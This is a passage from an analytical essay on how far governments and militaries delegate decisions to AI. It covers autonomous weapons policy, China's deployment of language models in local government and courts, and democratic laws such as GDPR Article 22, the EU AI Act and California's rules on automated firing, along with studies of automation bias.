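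In the nuclear resolution, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, four of them democracies, voted against it. The American, British and French votes seem inconsistent with those countries' own promises. The three countries probably objected because the text covers all warning and communication systems, and because nuclear powers dislike taking instructions about their arsenals from non-nuclear states. India, which did not vote against the resolution, told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

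Countries split in a similar way in talks on conventional autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the 128 members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed in Geneva to work towards an accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The convention works by consensus, so any member could have blocked a treaty. These votes show which governments want to avoid binding rules, but not what their armies do.

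### Targets and drones in current wars

Ukraine, Russia, Israel and the United States all use AI to find targets. They differ in how much checking remains.

Ukraine has used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, notably during the liberation of Kherson in 2022, according to Mishra and colleagues, but officers chose the targets. Delegation has gone further with drones. When jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, onboard software can finish the approach to a target the pilot has already picked. Both Ukraine and Russia have worked on drones that would also pick the target. Activists at the Geneva talks said that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some instances but were not yet widely used, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

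Israel's use of AI in Gaza shows that a large volume of decisions can remove human judgement even when no deadline forces a quick choice. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing anonymous intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds approving each one. The Israeli army denied that a machine chose its targets and said that analysts had to examine each one independently. If the report is right, the number of names largely explains the short reviews. Twenty officers working ten hours a day could approve 37,000 names in about a day at 20 seconds each, but would need six months at an hour each.

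An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has formal authority over the decision but little real authority. The list itself can also influence him. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that a system can steer a person without his noticing by controlling which choices he sees, and that his oversight may be illusory if he relies on the same data as the machine.

The best-known American system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in surveillance footage. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that, in exercises, an army corps using Maven had matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of roughly 2,000. American officials stress that commanders still approve every strike, but with so few people, each must accept much of the system's output without checking it.

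### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It divides weapons into those that attack only targets an operator has selected, those that select targets themselves while an operator can stop them, and those that select and attack targets without further intervention. Some need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

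The exemptions closely match the warship example. The Pentagon doesn't require this senior review for operator-supervised defences that protect crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, so its rules are looser when there is little time to respond.

The directive restricts less than people often assume. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Breaking Defense also quoted a statement that no programme had been required to undergo the review, so either no weapon had met the conditions for it or every weapon that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that nobody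 had defined an "appropriate" level of judgement or said who would determine it.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. His memorandum's aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary asking how he would protect troops and allies if a hurried revision cut testing or limited commanders' judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile endorsed a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If enacted, the bill would prevent a later secretary from dropping the phrase without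 Congress, though the phrase would be as vague in law as it is in the directive.

The public dispute did not slow anything by itself, but an autocrat who wanted the same change would not have had to explain it to senators.

### War or regime type

Exposure to war seems to predict battlefield delegation better than regime type does. Ukraine and Russia choose their leaders very differently, yet both have put software on drones to cope with the same jamming. Israel and the United States both hold competitive elections, but the reported 20-second checks come from Israel, which has been fighting the more intense war.

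Four countries are too few to settle the question, and the evidence about them is uneven. Israeli journalists could interview intelligence officers and publish what they heard, but a Russian journalist who did that would probably go to prison, so looser practices in Russia could easily stay hidden. The countries also differ in wealth, technical skill and the enemies they face, and a ruler can let drones strike more freely along an empty front line than in a crowded city. The United States is loosening its procedures without facing an invasion, which suggests that expecting a war with a strong rival can push a government almost as hard as fighting one.

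Regime type probably matters more for nuclear weapons, where the pressure to delegate comes from the vulnerability of one or a few leaders and from doubts about the officers who would have to act without them. An elected government can survive the death of its president because the law names a successor, whom officers will generally obey. A dictatorship may have no other agreed source of orders if its ruler dies.

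An insulated ruler can keep human officials in his licensing office, but he will need air defences that fire automatically if his neighbour buys fast missiles.

Military pressure for speed can also reach administrative offices. In a memorandum on drone defences, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told officials to treat delay in approving equipment as an operational risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Anyone who refuses a request must record the reason, and if an office doesn't act within 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office. Most of these changes only push people to work faster, but the memorandum also backs an AI system meant to coordinate and authorise the government's use of radio frequencies, and these authorisations are a kind of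 permit.

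## China: AI in government under Party control

China has no competitive national elections, but it is the main rival of the United States in AI. Its leaders should therefore feel little pressure to hand decisions to AI if that pressure comes from the fear of losing votes, but a great deal if it comes from foreign rivalry. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes the two countries as in a contest over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades. The commission exists to warn Congress about China, but Xi Jinping's instructions to the Politburo in April 2025 suggest that he takes the contest just as seriously.

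The test has a flaw, because Chinese officials compete with one another for promotion. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted. A mayor may therefore buy AI to impress his superiors without considering the United States. State-owned and private suppliers also compete to sell it to him.

### A target for the economy, none for the ministries

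In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan does not define the rate, and its list of smart devices includes phones, cars and household appliances. Consumers buying AI phones could therefore bring China closer to the target without any office changing how it works.

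The plan sets no numerical target for government offices. It calls on them to adopt AI "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion" and describes future services that would anticipate people's needs and handle paperwork from start to finish. It lists command and decision-making in public safety among the tasks that AI should improve. The plan's last part requires the Party's leadership throughout.

The UAE set a target for its government services and China did not, although China has the strongest rival of any autocracy and the UAE has no comparable one. If foreign rivalry pushed rulers to automate their ministries as strongly as it pushes them to buy weapons, China's plan should include such a target and the UAE's should not.

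### DeepSeek in city halls

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable language model nearly as good as the best American ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Chinese leaders then encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The Party chief of Zhengzhou, in central China, told senior officials to "make full use of AI to support decision-making", according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI to help* (2025).

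*PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome 2025) reports that 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March, a count taken from the Chinese think tank Zhiding. That would be about a fifth of mainland China's 364 governments at the provincial level and the level below, in under two months. The count is now old, and "fully deployed" may mean little more than a chatbot on a website. Local governments had also started earlier. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), had already listed more than 50 large models in provincial and local use.

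In the weeks of this rush, a good model became almost free and the leadership praised the company that made it, which gave ambitious officials an obvious reason to be seen using it. Foreign rivalry does not explain the speed of the rush well, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and the threat did not change in those weeks. Rivalry may still have mattered earlier, by giving the state a reason to support Chinese AI companies.

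Most of the published results concern speed. Those below for Futian come from Ma (2025), *City officials looking for DeepSeek help*; those for the hotline from China Services Info, *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*; those for the courts from China Daily (2025); and those for Huangpu from a report on government AI agents by CAICT and Peking University (December 2025).

| Place | What the AI does | Figures reported |
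|---|---|---|
| Futian district, Shenzhen | 70 "digital employees" work on government services | 11 main tasks, 240 service scenarios |
| Huangpu district, Guangzhou | Answers questions about the services of 37 departments | Understands what people want 95% of the time |
| A city's public hotline | Directs calls to the right office | Waiting time down 43%; 97% of calls directed correctly |
| Shenzhen courts | Helps with filing, document review, hearings and drafting | Preparing a document takes under five minutes instead of an hour |

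The figures come from the governments that bought these systems, and none measures how often officials rejected what a system proposed. CAICT and Peking University, which thank Alipay and several other suppliers for their help, have good reason to be enthusiastic, but they describe government agents as an early-stage technology with many scattered trials and little large-scale use.

Older and simpler software has gone further. In 2018 Shenzhen began approving some applications automatically within seconds, including graduates' requests to register as residents. The software compares each application with official records and, if everything matches, approves it without review by an official. This works because the rules require no judgment, as with the twenty-minute permit in the second invented monarchy, though Shenzhen's approvals are faster.

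Language models can also take on cases that require judgment. Shenzhen's list of AI uses in government includes a system that would read injured workers' medical bills and pick out treatments unrelated to the injury. Its stated purpose is to help staff review claims faster and to protect the insurance fund. Doctors disagree about whether back pain comes from a fall at work or from age, so a clerk who accepts the system's selection lets the system decide a question that matters to the worker.

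### What the rules reserve for people

China has written human control into at least four sets of rules, which differ in how much they keep for people.

| Rule | What people keep | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 (2021) | A person can refuse a decision made only by automated means if it greatly affects their rights | Whether a quick human signature is enough to avoid the rule |
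| Supreme People's Court opinions (2022) | The judge decides every case | Software may still warn a judge's superiors about him |
| Guidelines on large models in government (2025) | Models keep a "supportive" role | Manual review is only one of several suggested checks |
| Opinions on AI agents (2026) | Users keep "the ultimate decision-making authority" | Who the user is when an agent handles a citizen's application |

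Of the four articles, only Article 24 is written mainly for the person a decision affects, who can also demand an explanation. But if a state body breaks the law, its superiors or the data regulators are supposed to order a correction, so citizens often depend on one part of the state to discipline another.

The rules for courts have the strictest wording. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bars AI from deciding any case in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, and judges may refuse to use AI or stop using it at any time. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

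The rules for government offices are looser. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning commission jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which describe 13 uses, from answering questions to predicting market risks. Nearly all are worded as help for an official, who receives suggestions, drafts or warnings. But the guidelines are presented as a basic reference. To catch errors, they suggest "reasonably" chosen measures, including manual review, live monitoring and cross-checks between several models. An understaffed office could have a second model check the first and claim to have followed the guidelines.

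The same guidelines encourage offices to try out AI agents, which are hard to keep in a supportive role because they exist to carry out tasks. Two months later, CAICT and Peking University wrote that a language model in government only advises, while an agent can decide automatically within clear rules and the limits of its authorisation, for example by checking an applicant's documents and starting the approval process. They expect agents to develop from advisers into "virtual civil servants" that complete complex tasks alone in their own field.

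The government moved partway in that direction in May 2026, when three agencies issued opinions on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presented the opinions as part of AI Plus. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the opinions sort decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make by itself. They do not specify which decisions belong in which group. Agents in sensitive sectors may have to go through registration, testing and recalls. Suggested uses include assisting with administrative approvals, organising evidence for courts and guiding public opinion.

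If an agent checks a factory's application for a licensing office, the user is presumably the official, who has the final say. This rule gives the manufacturer no right to have a person review the file. Seven months after telling offices to keep language models in a supporting role, the government had accepted in principle that some decisions could be left to AI. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

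### Judges and the software that watches them

China's "smart courts" show how a rule can protect a judge's right to decide while software makes that right harder to use. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported, citing an article by a senior court technology official, that judges had to consult the AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. Five months later, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions giving judges the right to refuse the software. This looks like a correction of the earlier practice, though the court did not say so.

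The same opinions also direct courts to develop software that warns of rulings that deviate from the usual standard, checks for irregularities and looks for signs of corruption. A judge who wants to give a thief eight months in prison when similar cases suggest fourteen can still do so, but a warning may then reach the president of his court, and Chinese judges can be held responsible for their rulings for life. If he gives fourteen, he can point to the other cases. He therefore has a good reason to let the software decide, even though the decision is still his.

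In *Automating Fairness?* (2021), Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues argued that court software could narrow judges' discretion in this way and strengthen supervision by their superiors. On this view, judges lose real authority to whoever sets the standard, usually a higher court.

There is a decent case for such warnings. Local officials and wealthy litigants have long put pressure on Chinese judges, and a judge who has taken a bribe will often rule out of line with similar cases. The thief may be better off with a predictable fourteen-month sentence than with one that depends on the judge's personal connections. But the software can't distinguish a corrupt judge from a merciful one, so it warns both.

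Faster drafting could also give judges time to read files more carefully, or lead courts to assign them more cases. A judge who handles 300 cases a year and saves 55 minutes on one document in each gains 275 hours, about seven working weeks. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government finds that police, prosecutors and courts use AI nationwide but that training is "not mandatory or systematic", so many judges have probably never learned which mistakes to look for.

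### Signatures, red codes and unused systems

China has already automated decisions on a very large scale. From February 2020 until late 2022, phone software gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could board a train or enter a shop. The software applied fixed rules to data about people's movements and tests. Few people knew why their code had changed, and there were far too many users for officials to review each case.

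Officials could still step in, and in June 2022 some in Zhengzhou turned the health codes of 1,317 people red to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. Human control did not protect the depositors, since the software had treated them correctly until officials intervened to confine them. After an outcry the city punished five officials, two of whom, according to its announcement, had made the decision without authorisation. This explanation left open whether a higher authority could have ordered the same thing.

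Evidence that officials now approve whatever language models propose is harder to find. Chinese journalists can criticise a county office but rarely investigate the system as a whole, and the published performance figures leave out rejected proposals. Zhang Jun's warning to the courts is the closest thing to official criticism of over-reliance. He probably would not have raised the issue before the legislature if nobody in the courts relied too heavily on AI, but his warning did not indicate how often this happens.

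Official documents contain far more complaints about the opposite problem, systems that nobody really uses. The 2025 guidelines warn against "digital formalism", meaning digital projects that exist for show, and list forced or ineffective use as forms of it. CAICT's 2025 report on digital government describes local governments that chase a high rate of project launches and then neglect the systems, and low-level staff whose superiors keep them busy filling in online forms to prove they are working. The report covers digital government in general, but if AI follows the same pattern, some of the 72 governments that deployed DeepSeek were doing less with it than they claimed, and their clerks kept making decisions as before.

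Officials can therefore misrepresent AI's role by signing a machine's decisions as their own, or by telling their superiors that a machine has transformed an office where people still do the work. The pressure to look modern encourages them to exaggerate what the machine does. Once the system works well enough to save them time, they start signing its decisions as their own.

### The army belongs to the Party

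In March 2016 Chen Hanghui, of an army command college in Nanjing, wrote in the military press that the human brain would eventually be unable to keep up with the battlefield and that people would have to leave most decisions to intelligent machines. The analyst Elsa Kania made the idea known abroad in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Chen's statement was a forecast rather than a policy announcement, but it was hard to reconcile with the most important rule of the Chinese armed forces, which Mao Zedong stated in 1938 as "the Party commands the gun".

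The People's Liberation Army serves the Party rather than the state. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands it, and in most units a political commissar shares authority with the commander. A commissar can judge a colonel's loyalty from what the colonel says, whom he meets and how he lives. These methods don't work on an AI, so an AI with real command would fall outside the system the Party built to supervise its officers.

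Chinese military researchers have faced this limit. The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that a team at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College had built an "AI commander" to play the most senior officer in war games, because real senior commanders were too few and too busy for so many simulations. It made decisions without human help, and the researchers limited its memory so that it would forget as a person does. They could use it only in the laboratory, because the Party's command of the military rules out an AI leading troops.

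Later commentary in the military press has generally returned to the view that people should be in charge, and that AI should help commanders but can't take responsibility for a decision. The army has a practical reason to want such help, because its own writers have complained for a decade about officers who cannot judge a situation or make an operational decision. A weak commander may fight better with a good advisory system than without one, but he is also the least able to tell when the system is wrong.

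China's diplomatic position leaves a lot of room for weapons that choose targets. In 2018 it told UN talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. Among other things, a weapon must be impossible to switch off and able to learn beyond what people expect. A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself falls outside the definition if an operator can recall it. Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

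Such a drone doesn't conflict with the Party's command either, because it carries out an order from the Party's commanders. It may even strengthen that command, since human officers may refuse orders. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who led one of the army's best units, refused to take his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. A military court sent him to prison, and other officers carried out the order. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which suggests that Xi worries about his generals. He has good reasons both to keep AI out of high command and to want weapons that need fewer soldiers.

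### Human judgement or the Party's last word

The Chinese rules could reflect a sincere belief that people should make important decisions. The courts, government offices and the army have all adopted a version of this principle, and the Supreme People's Court's version applies no matter how good the technology gets. The officials who wrote the 2025 guidelines worried about invented facts and the government's credibility, as officials anywhere would. A farmer benefits from being able to insist that a person decide his case, whatever the Party's motives are.

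But the Party could also be protecting its own control over decisions, and it may value human judgement only when its leaders exercise it. If so, it would use AI to narrow the discretion of low-ranking officials such as county clerks and local judges while keeping its own, whereas a government that valued human judgement for its own sake would protect those officials' discretion.

On this test the second explanation does better. The 2025 guidelines tell counties to use the large models of higher-level governments instead of building their own. China has about 2,800 counties and similar units. A province that once had to persuade a hundred county chiefs to handle applications differently could change one model's instructions, and its proposals would change in every county by the next morning. The courts' deviation warnings also strengthen superiors. So would Chongqing's agent for monitoring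 and assessing how its districts handle incidents, which appears in CAICT's collection of cases. For the same reason, Beijing wants police forces to have the facial-recognition software that *AI-tocracy* found reduced protests, while the officers who use it remain answerable to the Party.

Responsibility may matter even more. The Party controls its officials largely by investigating, demoting and expelling them, none of which works on software. If software officially decided cases, no official could be blamed for a bad decision. Requiring a judge or an official to answer for each decision preserves this control even when he only signs it. This would explain why the rules are firm that a person is responsible but vague about how carefully he must check the software's output.

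Both motives may be present. Zhang Jun may sincerely care about fair trials and also know that the Party needs judges it can punish. Many governments also centralise software to save money, which is one of the guidelines' stated aims. The motives could be clearly distinguished only in a case where human judgement and Party control conflict, such as one in which a judge rejected the software's advice in a politically sensitive trial and kept his job. Such cases rarely become public.

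The guidelines' secrecy rules forbid officials to enter classified information into ordinary models and call for caution in using AI on classified networks. Much of what the leadership reads is secret, so officials will use language models on local matters such as a county's parking rules long before they use them on the Politburo's papers. The rules are meant to stop leaks, but for now they also slow delegation at the top, where it would harm the Party most.

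Information that reaches the top still comes from below. The guidelines call for models to analyse public reactions, measure whether policies work and simulate responses to emergencies. They also tell departments to filter out sensitive content and to draw on the news media's experience in reviewing content when they approve training data. In China that experience is largely in knowing what not to publish, so the models may have the blind spots that Farrell and colleagues warned about. Those blind spots would then affect every county that uses the same model.

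## Laws that require human oversight in democracies

Many democracies prohibit fully automated decisions on certain questions. The sceptic expects elected leaders and firms in open economies to delegate to AI sooner than insulated rulers, because leaders answer to voters and firms compete for customers, but these laws limit what they can delegate. China has similar rules, but its citizens mostly depend on one part of the state to correct another. People in democracies who think an automated decision has wronged them can sue, and the judge may rule against the government.

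### When a score counts as a decision

In 1978 France barred decisions about people's behaviour that rested only on a computer's profile of them. The EU-wide rule is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal consequences for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply when a contract requires an automated decision, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, state their case and contest the result.

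Much depends on the word "solely", because a bank could let software choose its borrowers, have a clerk sign each refusal and say that a person had decided. A German woman, called OQ in court papers, challenged a similar arrangement. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it outlined its method but kept the weights secret and said that the lenders made the actual decisions. Lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA works out a score, so they couldn't have explained it either.

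In *Judgment of the Court* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the ruling rests on this factual finding, so a score that lenders often ignore might not count. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges considered who had real authority rather than the bank's formal authority.

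The court also settled an old argument over whether Article 22 of the GDPR forbids such decisions or only lets people object to them, which Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) had weighed in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. The court called it a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody complains. An Amsterdam appeal court had reasoned similarly in April 2023, when it found that Uber's staff played little more than a symbolic part in closing the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud.

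Article 22 of the GDPR restrains governments less than companies, because a government can ask its parliament to authorise an automated decision. It also protects only individuals, so a company applying for a factory permit can't rely on it. Some countries, such as Germany, go further. Since 2017, German authorities may issue a fully automatic decision only if a statute allows it and the official would have had no discretion. A permit that leaves room for an official's judgement therefore still requires a person to be involved, however good the software is.

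### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The maker must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide by the compliance firm Compliance Kit.

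The strictest part covers software that identifies people remotely, for instance from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have confirmed it separately. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this double check disproportionate can waive it for the police, border guards and asylum offices, where a wrong match could do the most harm.

Article 14 does not require a person to decide each case. A benefits office might satisfy it if software settled 100,000 claims a year while three trained supervisors watched its error rates and could halt it. That arrangement would be close to letting the software act without review. Article 22 would still apply to the claims, so the government would need a law authorising the arrangement.

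The EU AI Act's high-risk list does not cover factory permits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, uses software that scores applications for public permits as an example of a system that is not high-risk but might still be biased. The Act exempts military systems entirely, so it does not slow delegation in air defence or drone warfare.

### California's rule on firing

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 22, and its states have mostly written rules for particular decisions. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed professional decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes a newer California law that bars clinics and hospitals from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

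On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on AI and firing (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). From July 2027 employers in California, including the state and its cities, may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result. If that person can't corroborate it, or thinks it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must give the employee a written notice naming a human contact, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about her.

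The reviewer may confirm the result with the same data the system used. If a faulty scanner records a warehouse worker as slow, the software will recommend dismissing her, and a manager who checks the scanner's log will agree. Managers can also consult evaluations, colleagues or witnesses, but they are not required to.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $150 of a manager's time and the state catches one violation in ten, an employer that skips the review saves $150 and pays an average of $50 in penalties. Larger employers face a greater risk because prosecutors can sue for punitive damages and, once they show that a firm used such a system, the firm has to prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system.

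Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. He agreed that unregulated software could harm workers but objected to notification duties for firms using "even the most innocuous tools", according to Elletson (2025) in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. The law he signed is narrower. The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and required employers to give notice before using most such systems, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that gave people a chance to appeal against AI-influenced decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, but in August 2025 its legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026.

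### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Human review can fail even when officials actually look at each case. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used software to score childcare benefit applications by risk of error or fraud, and a foreign nationality raised the score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they got no explanation of why an application had scored high.

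An official who knows only that a file is suspicious will look for something wrong with it. The authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back over a small mistake. A family that had received €15,000 and couldn't document €500 of its own contribution might owe the full €15,000. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and many went into debt or lost their homes. A parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the next month.

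The software was only part of the cause, since people wrote the harsh repayment rules and the country's highest administrative court upheld them until 2019. But the affair became a standard argument for regulating AI in government, and campaigners and members of the European Parliament cited it during the negotiations over the AI Act. The affair better supports controlling what a system measures than adding a reviewer, because the tax authority already had reviewers.

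### Can people catch a machine's mistakes?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, since they tend to defer to bad advice and override good advice. He thinks the policies may also do harm by making a faulty system look safe and by letting agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the official who approved the decision.

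An experiment by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues shows how large the problem can be. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten images but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
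| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced readers missed more than half of the errors. Without them every wrong suggestion would have stood, but they did worse than the supposed system on the images it got right. If they behaved the same way with a real system that was right 98% of the time, their final answers would be right only about 81% of the time. At these rates, their review helps only if the system is right less than about 72% of the time. The sample was small, and reviewers would probably learn to trust a better system more, so the figures can't be applied directly to a benefits office.

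Evidence from other settings supports the same conclusion. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* and found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone beat the person. In an experiment published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

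Some evidence from Dutch civil servants supports Green's critics. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked people to make decisions about teachers' contracts with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Across three experiments, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In one, the 904 participants were more likely to follow negative advice when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The last experiment, with 1,345 civil servants soon after the benefits affair, did not show that pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, people can learn to review machine advice better, though perhaps only while they remember the scandal.

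Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it is suitable and that human oversight of it works, and then get public approval. This would slow governments far more than requiring an official's signature does. It would also depend on the public being able to refuse, which an insulated ruler's subjects cannot do.

Human oversight can serve purposes other than accuracy. A parent accused of fraud may want someone to hear her explanation, and a court needs someone to question. These reasons for requiring a person would remain even if the software made fewer mistakes than officials, but they are harder to defend against a finance minister who can count the errors avoided and the salaries saved.

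### The cost of a real review

How much a human oversight law slows delegation to AI depends on what regulators and courts accept as oversight. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that human oversight of a high-risk system would cost its user about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours, or about seven seconds per application at an agency that receives 100,000 a year. That would hardly slow the agency down. If officials spent half an hour on each application, they would need 50,000 hours, at a cost of €2 million.

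The best evidence that EU data law slows companies covers the whole GDPR, whose consent and storage rules affect far more businesses than Article 22 does. Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated that two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and used 15% less computing power. Firms that store less data probably automate fewer decisions, but the researchers did not measure this. No study seems to have isolated the effect of a human-oversight rule on how much organisations delegate.

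Democracies differ less in their use of AI management tools than in their laws on them. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers reported at least one tool that automates part of managing workers, against 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Japan has no rule like Article 22, so something other than law must explain its low figure. The survey counts tools that only monitor or recommend, so European firms might use nearly as many tools as American firms but let them make fewer decisions.

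Courts have stopped some systems outright. In February 2020 judges in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked personal data to find people likely to commit welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Article 22 of the GDPR might well have allowed SyRI, because officials still made the decisions.

### Competitiveness and the delay of the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amendment left Article 14 unchanged, but overseers will have no duties under it for another year or more.

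The law's official reason for the delay is that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and member states were late in setting up the authorities to check them. This is a reasonable ground for delay, since firms can't easily comply without those standards.

Competitiveness was also a reason. The European Commission presented its proposal in November 2025 as part of a programme to make the EU more competitive and a global leader in AI. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million, at most about 0.002% of the EU's yearly output. When the member governments approved the final text, Cyprus's deputy minister Marilena Raouna called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The wider simplification drive stems from reports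 on Europe's economic weakness by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, two former Italian prime ministers, according to the same statement.

The savings are so small that competition is very unlikely to have forced the EU to act. Fear of falling behind may have mattered more than the savings, as it did for the Swedish politicians who paid for railways during a distant war. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, late standards will no longer explain the delay.

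The amending law also weakened a general training duty. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now only have to take measures to support it. The training duties for overseers of high-risk systems remain. A companion proposal would amend the GDPR to make it easier for companies to automate decisions about contracts, even where a person could have made them. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the European Parliament was still working on that proposal when it agreed on the AI changes in May 2026.

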